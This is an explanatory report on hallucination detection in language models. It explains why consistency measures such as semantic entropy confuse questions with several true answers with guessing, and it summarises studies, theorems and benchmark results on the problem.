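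The facets of one person should behave the same way. Most texts about Albert Einstein call him a physicist, so a model asked for his occupation will probably give that answer nearly every time. Texts about Benjamin Franklin describe him in several roles, so short answers about him are more likely to vary. A model can also list several occupations in one answer instead of choosing one.

In practice, though, training a model to follow instructions seems to push it towards a single answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the prompt specified how often the model should give each answer, such as 30% and 70% of the time. For every set of proportions tested, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of 200 calls at temperature 1. When it answered real survey questions in the role of a described person, all 50 answers were identical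 in 57 of 100 cases.

Two readings that are equally common in the training text may therefore not be equally common in a chat model's answers, so agreement among those answers is weak evidence that a question has only one right answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that repeated sampling reveals the alternatives only if the model gives them comparable probabilities.

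Asking for all the readings at once does not fully solve the problem. When *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) tried this with ambiguous database requests, models listed only some of the readings, typically the most straightforward ones.

### Signals inside the model for familiar names

Models carry information about what a name refers to, at least when the surrounding text makes it clear. Sakata and colleagues examined Llama-2-7B's internal representations as it processed sentences about Georgia the country and Georgia the American state. The representations of the two Georgias were mixed together at the input but formed clearly separate groups eight layers into the network.

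A different signal marks whether a name is familiar at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. One component responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan", and another to unknown ones such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two components distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

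The researchers then tested whether changing the strength of these components affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also caused a refusal about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in larger models.

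Part of the mechanism involves attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words as it writes. Certain attention heads bring facts about a name into the answer. The "unknown" component made these heads attend less to the name, so they had less information about it to bring in.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a "known entity" signal switches this default off. It answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

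### A familiar name is not a known fact

The "known entity" signal can also misfire without interference. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes recognised a name but had no other information about the person. The signal could still switch off the refusal, and the model then made up a plausible answer.

The way Ferrando and colleagues sorted names points to the same limit. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. A player could therefore count as known if the model got his team and birthplace right but his birth year wrong. To predict wrong answers, they had to look for another component, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. In a small Gemma chat model, this component separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

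The difference between recognizing a person and knowing facts about them is especially important for famous people. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his link with Chicago is real and common in the training text. Cheang and colleagues call such errors associated hallucinations, because they rest on something the model has learned about the person. An unassociated hallucination is closer to a blind guess, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston.

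To tell the types of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer in two small open models and measured how much the predicted answer changed. A large change meant that the error depended on the name. In LLaMA-3-8B, the share of each type varied with how many people read the subject's Wikipedia article.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
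|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Models were much more accurate on popular subjects overall, but associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects, compared with 1% on the least popular. Detectors were much worse at catching associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on LLaMA, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the way answers were sorted builds in some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, but interventions on other parts of the network also showed that similarity.

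Shared names add a further risk because the component that responds to "Michael Jordan" presumably does so whichever man the user means, unless the context distinguishes them. A model that knows a lot about the basketball player but very little about the computer scientist could therefore answer a question about the computer scientist confidently, with a guess or a fact about the wrong man.

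## Why do consistency checks mistake several true answers for error?

Semantic entropy depends only on how a model's answers divide among different meanings, so a model that knows several true answers, such as the names of Jupiter's moons, can get the same score as a model that is guessing.

### Two questions with the same score

Suppose a model answers "What was Benjamin Franklin's occupation?" ten times, with only the random seed changed. It replies "scientist" four times, "diplomat" three times, "printer" twice and "writer" once, all of which are true.

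The same model is then asked ten times where an obscure engraver was born. It answers "Leeds" four times, "Hull" three times, "York" twice and "Derby" once. The engraver can have been born in only one town, so at least six of these answers are false.

Discrete semantic entropy uses only the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which are the same for both questions:

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

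No threshold flags the question about the engraver's birthplace without also flagging the one about Franklin; a threshold of 1 nat flags both, and 1.5 nats flags neither. If the answers about Franklin had split 3, 3, 2, 2 instead, they would have scored 1.37 nats, and the detector would have ranked ten true answers as riskier than the guesses about the engraver.

Several other detectors fail to separate the two questions. In the table, the exact match rate and SelfCheckGPT compare the ten answers with an original answer, "scientist" or "Leeds". SelfCheckGPT's judge is assumed to output "no" whenever an answer names a different occupation or town.

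| Measure | Franklin's occupation | Engraver's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 1.28 nats | 1.28 nats |
| Number of semantic sets | 4 | 4 |
| Exact match rate | 40% | 40% |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no variant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True answers among the ten | 10 | 4 at most |

Manakul and colleagues expected a model's answers about someone as well known as Lionel Messi to be consistent. But Benjamin Franklin is known for several professions, while Messi is known for one, so answers about Franklin can vary more even if the model is equally accurate about both men.

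The problem also affects methods that score a single answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, consider sequence probability, which scores an answer by the probability that the model gives to its whole text. If a question has N equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N, and its uncertainty score is −log(1/N) = log N. That is 0.69 nats for two right answers, 1.39 for four and 1.95 for Elizabeth Taylor's seven husbands. The score rises with the number of right answers, even though the model in this idealised case gives no probability to wrong ones.

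### Why grouping by meaning does not help

Semantic entropy already ignores one kind of harmless variation, differences in wording, by grouping answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the method, illustrates this with three answers about the capital of France that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. If they are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy stays at 0.94 because no two answers mean the same thing.

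Franklin's occupations are like the second list. Grouping merges "scientist" with "He was a scientist", but "scientist" and "diplomat" mean different things, so four groups remain. The high score is appropriate for the capital of France, because at most one of the three cities can be right. Kuhn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to answers in general, writing that "answering with inconsistent meanings shows poor reliability". This holds only when the answers conflict, since answers with different meanings can all be true, as Franklin's occupations are.

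The method takes its entropy measure from classification, where the possible outputs are mutually exclusive. Kuhn and colleagues note, for example, that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Each answer likewise belongs to only one group, but claims in different groups can both be true of Franklin.

The program has some of the information it would need to tell these cases apart, because its entailment model labels a pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. But when two answers fail the two-way entailment test, the program keeps them separate whether the label is neutral or contradiction.

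| Two answers to one question | Does one entail the other? | Can both be true? | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boston", "He was born in Boston" | Yes, in both directions | Yes | 1 |
| "1998", "1 October 1998" | Only the date entails the year | Yes | 2 |
| "Scientist", "diplomat" | No | Yes | 2 |
| "Leeds", "Hull" | No | No | 2 |

The dates come from the BSkyB example. Farquhar and colleagues list three sampled answers for it, one with the year and two with the full date. If the year and the full date count as different meanings, those three answers alone would give a discrete semantic entropy of 0.64 nats, the same as if one answer were "Leeds" and two were "Hull". Semantic entropy flagged the answer, but ordinary entropy over wordings did not. Farquhar and colleagues say that separating a year from a full date would be correct in some contexts, so grouping the answers requires judging what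 the asker wants.

A looser rule could merge two answers when either one entails the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but it could also hide real conflicts. "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" both entail "1998", so if the program compared each new answer with "1998", it would put two conflicting dates in one group and report no uncertainty. The looser rule would not help with Franklin, because neither "scientist" nor "diplomat" entails the other.

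Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most such detectors are clustering methods, which measure how far apart the answers are, not whether they are true. They warn that bad clustering can split one belief into several groups and inflate the score. That describes the BSkyB error. With Franklin, however, the program groups the answers correctly and the score is still misleading, so a better entailment model would not solve the problem.

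### Separating the question's spread from the model's ignorance

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) gives the most thorough mathematical account. It contrasts two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin, while "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas.

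Their analysis compares two probability distributions over the possible answers, after grouping by meaning. The true distribution, p*, gives each right answer its proper share, and p is the model's own distribution. They then split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The three terms are defined as follows, with each sum running over the answers y:

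- cross-entropy(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) log p(y), the total uncertainty
- H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y), the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part
- KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) log [p*(y) / p(y)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the epistemic part

The equation holds because adding the last two lines cancels the log p* terms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

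When a question has only one right answer, the true distribution, p*, gives that answer a probability of 1. The true distribution is less clear for Franklin's occupations, because no fact determines how probable each one should be. Tomov and colleagues estimate p* from how often Wikipedia states each fact, assuming that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text.

The table applies the equation to the two examples, treating the shares among the ten answers as the model's exact probabilities.

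| What is true | Aleatoric, H(p*) | Epistemic, KL(p*‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin: the true shares match the model's | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Franklin: the four occupations have equal shares | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| Engraver: only "Leeds" is right | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Engraver: only "Hull" is right | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Engraver: only "Derby" is right | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28 in every row because it is computed from p alone. The epistemic part, which a detector should measure, ranges from 0 to 2.30. The total would also be a poor guide, since it is lower for the engraver born in Leeds than for Franklin in the first row.

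If the engraver was born in none of the four towns, the model appears to give the right answer zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. Tomov and colleagues avoid this by assigning a probability of 0.01 to any right answer missing from the samples, which gives a divergence of about 4.6.

### Why disagreement is informative when one answer is right

When a question has a single right answer y*, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to −log p(y*), which depends only on the probability the model gives to that answer. Tomov and colleagues use this to prove two theorems about entropy.

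The first theorem shows that high entropy must mean high epistemic uncertainty. Let δ be an entropy threshold, and let α be the largest probability that any single answer can have when the entropy is at least δ. Then

if H(p) ≥ δ, then KL(p*‖p) ≥ −log α.

High entropy means that no answer has a probability above some small α, so the right answer doesn't either.

To find α, imagine one answer with probability α and the rest of the probability divided evenly among the other K − 1 answers, which makes the entropy as high as it can be for that α. Setting this entropy equal to the threshold gives

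−α log α − (1 − α) log [(1 − α)/(K − 1)] = δ.

For four possible towns and an entropy of 1.28, α is about 0.46, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.77, whichever town is right. The engraver's figures are all higher. The lowest is 0.92, for "Leeds", because even this most probable answer has a probability of only 0.4.

The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. At the same entropy, the minimum falls to 0.36 with ten possible towns and to about 0.2 with a hundred. One town could then have most of the probability while many others share the rest.

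The second theorem concerns low entropy, which usually means low epistemic uncertainty but not always. A model may be confidently wrong, as when one gave "baseball" three times as Masahito Noto's sport, so the theorem can only limit how often this happens. It uses three quantities:

- γ is the smallest probability that the model's top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ, for thresholds up to log 2.
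- L is the model's average loss, meaning the average of −log p(y*) over all questions.
- q is the share of questions on which the entropy is at most δ.

Among those low-entropy questions, the epistemic uncertainty is at most −log γ with a probability of at least

1 − L / [−log(1 − γ) × q].

The proof adds up the loss from confident errors. When the top answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the question adds at least −log(1 − γ) to the loss. A model with a low average loss therefore cannot make many such errors.

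If the threshold is 0.33 nats, the entropy of a nine-to-one split, then γ is 0.9. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80% of questions fall below the threshold, the formula guarantees that at least 84% of the low-entropy questions have an epistemic uncertainty of no more than 0.11. If the average loss is 2, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Low entropy is therefore reassuring only when the model is already good at that kind of question.

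Trivia tests mostly assume one right answer per question. Together, the theorems explain why consistency-based detectors did well on these tests and show how much that success depended on this assumption.

### What changes when several answers are right

Both proofs assume that only one answer is right. In the first, the epistemic uncertainty is high because the right answer's probability is low. When several answers are right, each can have a modest probability even when the model is not mistaken. If the model's shares for Franklin match the true ones, the epistemic uncertainty is zero at an entropy of 1.28 or any other value.

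The second proof assumes that a good model has a low average loss. When a question has several right answers, even a perfect model has to spread its probability across them, so its loss cannot fall below the entropy of the true distribution. Low entropy can then be a sign that the model is underestimating some of the right answers. Suppose that the true shares of Franklin's occupations are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but a model gives "scientist" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its entropy is only 0.17, but its divergence from the true distribution is 1.50. That is higher than the divergence when the model correctly guesses that an engraver was born in Leeds.

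Tomov and colleagues saw this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Their entropy fell to zero on most questions, even those with several right answers, and their average divergence was substantially higher than the base models'. Such a model would seldom cause a false alarm about Franklin, because it would give the same occupation nearly every time.

A model that always answers "scientist" is right about Franklin every time, but the divergence penalises it for leaving out his other careers. This points to a weakness in using the divergence to measure error. The penalty makes sense if the user wants the full range of answers, but much less if one true answer is enough.

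The probability that an answer falls outside the valid set bears more directly on false alarms. It is 0 for both models of Franklin and at least 0.6 for the engraver. Semantic entropy also fails to track this probability, since the entropy is 1.28 for both the engraver and the first model of Franklin.

Having several right answers would be less of a problem if the detector knew how many there were. Tomov and colleagues consider a question on which all K possible answers are equally right. The epistemic uncertainty can then be calculated exactly from the model's probabilities:

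KL(p*‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(y)

High entropy is usually the warning sign, but when a question has several correct answers, low entropy shows that the model is neglecting some of them. A low score can therefore be good or bad depending on the type of question, and in practice the detector has no information about the type.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. One of its examples is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers. On questions with little ambiguity, errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose, but on highly ambiguous questions the error rate was similar whether entropy was low or high.

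### Why no formula based on the shares can work

One might hope to replace entropy with a cleverer formula. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula can recover the epistemic uncertainty from the model's distribution alone. They call this non-identifiability. For any distribution p over K ≥ 2 answers and any function f, there are two possible true distributions, p₁* and p₂*, such that

KL(p₁*‖p) = 0 and KL(p₂*‖p) ≥ log K.

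The proof takes three steps:

1. Let p₁* equal p. The divergence between identical distributions is zero.
2. Let p₂* give all the probability to the answer that the model considers least likely. If that answer has probability m under p, the divergence is −log m.
3. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/K. Hence −log m ≥ log K.

f(p) is the same in both cases because p has not changed. Suppose a model gives four answers shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true shares are the same, and 2.30 if only the rarest answer is right. The second value is well above the minimum of log 4, or 1.39.

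The same argument applies to the probability of a wrong answer. If all four answers are valid, that probability is 0, and if only the rarest is valid, it is 0.9. The result therefore does not depend on how one defines the true distribution of Franklin's occupations.

Similar limits exist outside language models. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) studies networks that learn from synthetic data to make statistical predictions. It proves that even in a simple case with normally distributed noise, the prediction alone is not enough to tell how much of its variance comes from the underlying signal and how much from noise. A total variance of 1 could be 0.2 from the signal and 0.8 from noise, or the reverse.

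Adjusting for a question's ambiguity would not be enough either, because entropy measures only how widely the answers spread, not which ones are right. Suppose the true entropy for Franklin's occupation were known to be 1.28, and the detector subtracted this from the model's entropy. The ten true answers would correctly score 0. But a model that replied "lawyer" four times, "painter" three times, "surgeon" twice and "priest" once would also score 0, although every answer is false.

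Asking several models instead of one has the same problem. A common measure of their disagreement is mutual information, the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models. It is high when each model puts most of its probability on one answer but the models favor different answers. When a question has one right answer, high mutual information is a good warning sign, because it occurs only if the averaged distribution has high entropy, and the first theorem then applies.

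When a question has several right answers, mutual information can be as misleading as semantic entropy. If one model always describes Franklin as a scientist, another as a diplomat, a third as a printer and a fourth as a writer, their mutual information is 1.39, the maximum for four answers, even though every answer is true. If the true shares of the four answers are equal, the average of the models' distributions is also exactly right.

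The non-identifiability result shows that the same shares can come from knowledge or from ignorance, but not how often each happens in practice. It also applies only to detectors that see just the shares. Anyone who reads the two lists of answers can tell them apart, because one man can be both a scientist and a diplomat but cannot be born in both Leeds and Hull. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) tries to give detectors this kind of logical information. Compatible answers can still be false, though. One man could be a lawyer, a painter, a surgeon and a priest, but Franklin was none of these.

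## What happens to detectors in tests with several valid answers?

Only experiments can show how much the non-identifiability result matters for detectors in practice. In one of the two main experiments, detectors' performance fell almost to chance when questions had several right answers, but in the other, agreement among a model's answers remained a good sign that they were right. These results can both hold because the experiments asked the models for different things and measured error differently. Later tests suggest that detectors get clearly worse on such questions but remain somewhat useful.

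### Scores close to chance

Tomov and colleagues tested detectors on two question sets, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions), adapted from the older MAQA and AmbigQA. Each question asks for one of several right answers, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" For this question, the true distribution p*, based on Wikipedia counts, is 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen.

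The researchers drew 30 answers to each question from six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They calculated each question's epistemic uncertainty, the divergence KL(p*‖p), and checked whether each detector's risk scores ranked the questions in the same order as this uncertainty. Their concordance score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher risk score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is chance level.

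For comparison, they ran the same detectors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions they treat as having one right answer each. The table gives the lowest and highest score across the six models.

| Detector | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (graded similarity of answers) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
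| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of the internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe of the internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble, which measures disagreement among Llama, Gemma and Qwen, fell the most, from 0.85 or more to chance. Iterative prompting, which tests whether a model changes its answer after seeing a different one in the prompt, was designed for questions with several answers but did no better than semantic entropy. For every model, the linear probe did best or tied for best on MAQA*, but its scores were low.

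TriviaQA is an imperfect control because about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues report. The contrast with questions that have only one answer may therefore be sharper than the table shows. Instruction training also lowered some TriviaQA scores. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, because when a model gives the same answer 30 times, the detector has no variation to use for ranking.

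The AmbigQA* questions are less ambiguous than those in MAQA*, which may be why detectors scored higher on them. Their true distributions have an average entropy of 0.64 nats, against 1.11 for MAQA*. The gap also appeared in a coarser test of whether a question's epistemic uncertainty was above log 2, where semantic entropy on the base Gemma model scored 0.75 on AmbigQA* but still only 0.56 on MAQA*.

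Tomov and colleagues also sorted the questions by ambiguity. Scores fell as the entropy of the true distribution rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked questions in the wrong order. This reversal is consistent with the theory, because a model with low entropy on such questions may be neglecting right answers.

Errors in the Wikipedia counts do not seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers counted facts in RedPajama, a much larger collection of web text, semantic entropy on the base Gemma model scored 0.55 on MAQA* and 0.65 on AmbigQA*, almost the same as with the Wikipedia counts. With The Pile, another large collection, it scored 0.53 and 0.60.

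Larger models made the contrast stronger. In the Gemma 3 family, semantic entropy improved with size on TriviaQA but deteriorated on MAQA*.

| Gemma 3 base model | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the right answers and produces guesses, so its answers still vary because it lacks the knowledge. A larger model has learned more of the right answers, so variation in its answers is weaker evidence that they are made up.

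### A more hopeful result from lists

The original MAQA questions come from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which reports a more encouraging result. The study collected 2,042 questions that need several answers, of which 642 test factual knowledge, 400 test mathematics and 1,000 test commonsense reasoning. One factual question is who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and the right answer is Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. The study compared results on these questions with results on similar questions that have one answer.

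Detectors that use the model's token probabilities did worse on the questions with several answers. The best of them used the entropy of each answer's first token. Across six open models, its average AUROC on factual questions fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The more right answers a question had, the less probability the model gave to any one of them.

Response consistency held up better. To measure it, Yang and colleagues drew five lists for each question and averaged the similarity of every pair of lists. These are the AUROC scores on factual questions:

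| Model | One answer | Several answers | Both kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Detection scores barely change on average, but the change varies a lot between models. On questions with several answers, the score fell by 0.20 for Qwen1.5-7B and rose by 0.09 for Mistral-7B. For GPT-4, the score was 0.71 on a mixture of both kinds of question, lower than on either kind alone. This can happen when answers to one kind are usually more consistent than answers to the other, so a consistency score that is normal for one kind would be suspicious for the other. Detectors in everyday use face a mixture, so the 0.71 is more relevant than GPT-4's other two scores.

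Two examples from Llama-3-8B show how the method works with lists. Asked who voiced the muses in Disney's *Hercules*, the model gave five lists with few names in common, and the only correct name in any of them was Roz Ryan. The consistency score was 0.19, a clear sign that the answers were unreliable. Asked for the members of the Ivy League, the model gave nearly identical lists, but four of the five had "Cornerstone" in place of Cornell. The consistency score was 0.83, so the detector would probably miss this error.

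A response with the Ivy League error would also count as correct, because more than half of its items would be true. Too few responses were entirely correct for a stricter rule. The high AUROC scores therefore show that consistency can separate mostly true lists from mostly false ones, but not that it can find a single invented name in a good list.

### Why both results can hold

Suppose a model has learned the names of all three *Britain's Got Talent* judges. If someone asks for the full list five times, the model can give the same three names each time, which is perfectly consistent. If someone asks for one judge ten times, it might name Cowell four times and Morgan and Holden three times each, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.09 nats. The model has the same information in both cases, but its answers look uncertain only in the second.

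Asking for the whole list turns a question with several right answers into one with a single right answer, the complete list. Disagreement between answers is then a sign of error again, because two different lists cannot both be complete and correct. This fits the theory of Tomov and colleagues, whose guarantees apply when only one answer is right.

The advantage also holds when the list of right answers is long. On 50 questions that averaged 33 right answers each, Llama-3-8B's consistency score had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on the other factual questions in MAQA.

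Lists may help less when a question has several readings. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, where consistency scored 0.82 both on questions with one answer and on those with several. But the model tended to settle on one reading even when the prompt said that there were several answers. When asked which religion has the most followers in Africa, it listed "Christians" and "Christianity", the same answer in different words. Its responses were consistent partly because it left out other readings, so the detector had few varied answers to misclassify.

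The studies also differ in what they count as an error. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the listed items were true. Tomov and colleagues measured how far the model's answers were from the frequencies in Wikipedia, but a model can differ from these frequencies without saying anything false.

### Should a model match Wikipedia's frequencies?

One AmbigQA* question asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. The Wikipedia counts are 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If a model answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time, then

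KL(p*‖p) = 0.67 ln(0.67/0.99) + 0.33 ln(0.33/0.01) = 0.89

although the model is never wrong. Another model might answer "Elsa" 60% of the time, "Anna" 20% and "Olaf", who is a snowman, 20%. Its divergence is only 0.24, even though one answer in five is false.

Semantic entropy ranks these two models the other way round. It is 0.06 for the model that is never wrong and 0.95 for the one that sometimes says "Olaf". Someone who wants to catch false answers would prefer this ranking, but it would lower the detector's concordance score.

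The frequencies are a doubtful standard. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would reach p*, even with unlimited data. They defend the frequencies with evidence that models' answer probabilities follow such counts. They also found that the models came closer to p* on facts that Wikipedia states more often.

Even if models did match Wikipedia's frequencies, their answers would not be more accurate. Wikipedia mentions Elsa more often than Anna, but a model doesn't need to answer "Elsa" two times out of three, since a person who always says "Anna" makes no mistake. Other text collections give similar results, which shows that the counts are fairly stable, but not that a model should imitate them. Instruction training also has goals other than copying the frequencies of text.

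Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the same standard. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses both sets of questions and treats the counts as the true measure of the questions' ambiguity, on the grounds that the counts do not depend on any model's predictions. However, what people choose to write about does affect the counts.

A more direct measure of error is the share of a model's answers that fall outside the valid set V:

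w = 1 − Σ p(y), with the sum running over the answers y in V.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar idea. It defines the set of all valid answers to a prompt, where validity depends on correctness for factual questions, and treats variety as expected when that set contains several answers.

The divergence mixes this share of false answers with something else. Let p_V be the model's distribution over the valid answers alone, rescaled to add up to 1. Every valid answer then has probability p(y) = (1 − w) p_V(y), and putting this into the formula for the divergence gives

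KL(p*‖p) = −log(1 − w) + KL(p*‖p_V).

The first term depends only on how often the model is wrong, and the second only on how its right answers are divided among the valid options. The table applies this to four possible models for the *Frozen* question.

| Answers | Share outside the valid set, w | Term for false answers | Term for dividing the right ones | KL | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
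| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Elsa 60%, Anna 20%, Olaf 20% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Elsa 1%, Anna 1%, Olaf 98% | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 3.97 | 0.11 |

Replacing the divergence with w would not change the results on single-answer questions. When only one answer is right, the term for division among the right answers is zero, so both measures rank the questions in the same order.

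Scores on MAQA* and AmbigQA* would probably rise, because a detector would no longer lose credit for trusting a model that always says "Elsa". The reversal on highly ambiguous questions could shrink or disappear, since it depends on treating such repetition as an error. The effect may be largest for models trained to follow instructions, which gave a single answer to most questions. The published scores do not separate the two terms, so the size of the change is unknown.

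False alarms would remain. In the table, the model that matches p* exactly has an entropy of 0.63, while the one that almost always outputs "Olaf" has an entropy of 0.11. Any threshold low enough to flag the second model also flags the first.

The measure w also has limits. It gives a perfect score to a chatbot that never mentions Anna, and it counts any true answer missing from the valid set as an error.

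### Tests that accept any right answer

In some newer studies, researchers ask a model for one answer, as Tomov and colleagues did, but count it as correct if it matches any valid answer. These studies therefore come close to testing detectors against w.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers for *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. A third concern people who won awards or held political office, and the rest cover regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. A typical question asks for one person who received an award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the type of question.

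The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Consistency is the agreement among sampled answers, and the last column is a confidence score derived from semantic entropy.

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Consistency | Confidence from semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 45.2% |

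As the number of right answers grew, the model was right more often but agreed with itself less. Consistency was close to accuracy for questions with one right answer but 26 points below it for questions with six, so a user who read consistency as the chance of being right would trust the model far too little on those questions.

The detectors' ability to rank answers suffered less. The AUROC of consistency fell from 0.802 on single-answer questions to 0.753 on an equal mixture of all four kinds, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 to 0.725. These losses are much smaller than the fall to between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA*. The comparison is rough, because the models and questions differ and a quarter of the questions in the mixture have only one right answer. Still, it suggests that much of the fall on MAQA* comes from using divergence as the measure of error.

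Wang and colleagues also found a larger effect in larger models. From questions with one right answer to questions with six, consistency fell by 15.4 points for the 70B Llama model and 5.6 points for the 8B model. The larger model could give more of the right answers and alternated among them. This matches the pattern in the Gemma family, although the two studies measured error differently.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the model's probabilities for all the sampled answers instead of measuring their agreement. A model that splits its probability between two answers can still get a high confidence score this way. On the full mixture, the method reached an AUROC of 0.767, only slightly better than the 0.753 for consistency.

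Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared ambiguous and unambiguous questions directly, using 2,002 questions from AmbigQA. They report a prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds the answers with the highest risk scores. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the results for semantic entropy:

| Model | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions |
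|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B, further trained to give varied answers | 0.58 | 0.48 |

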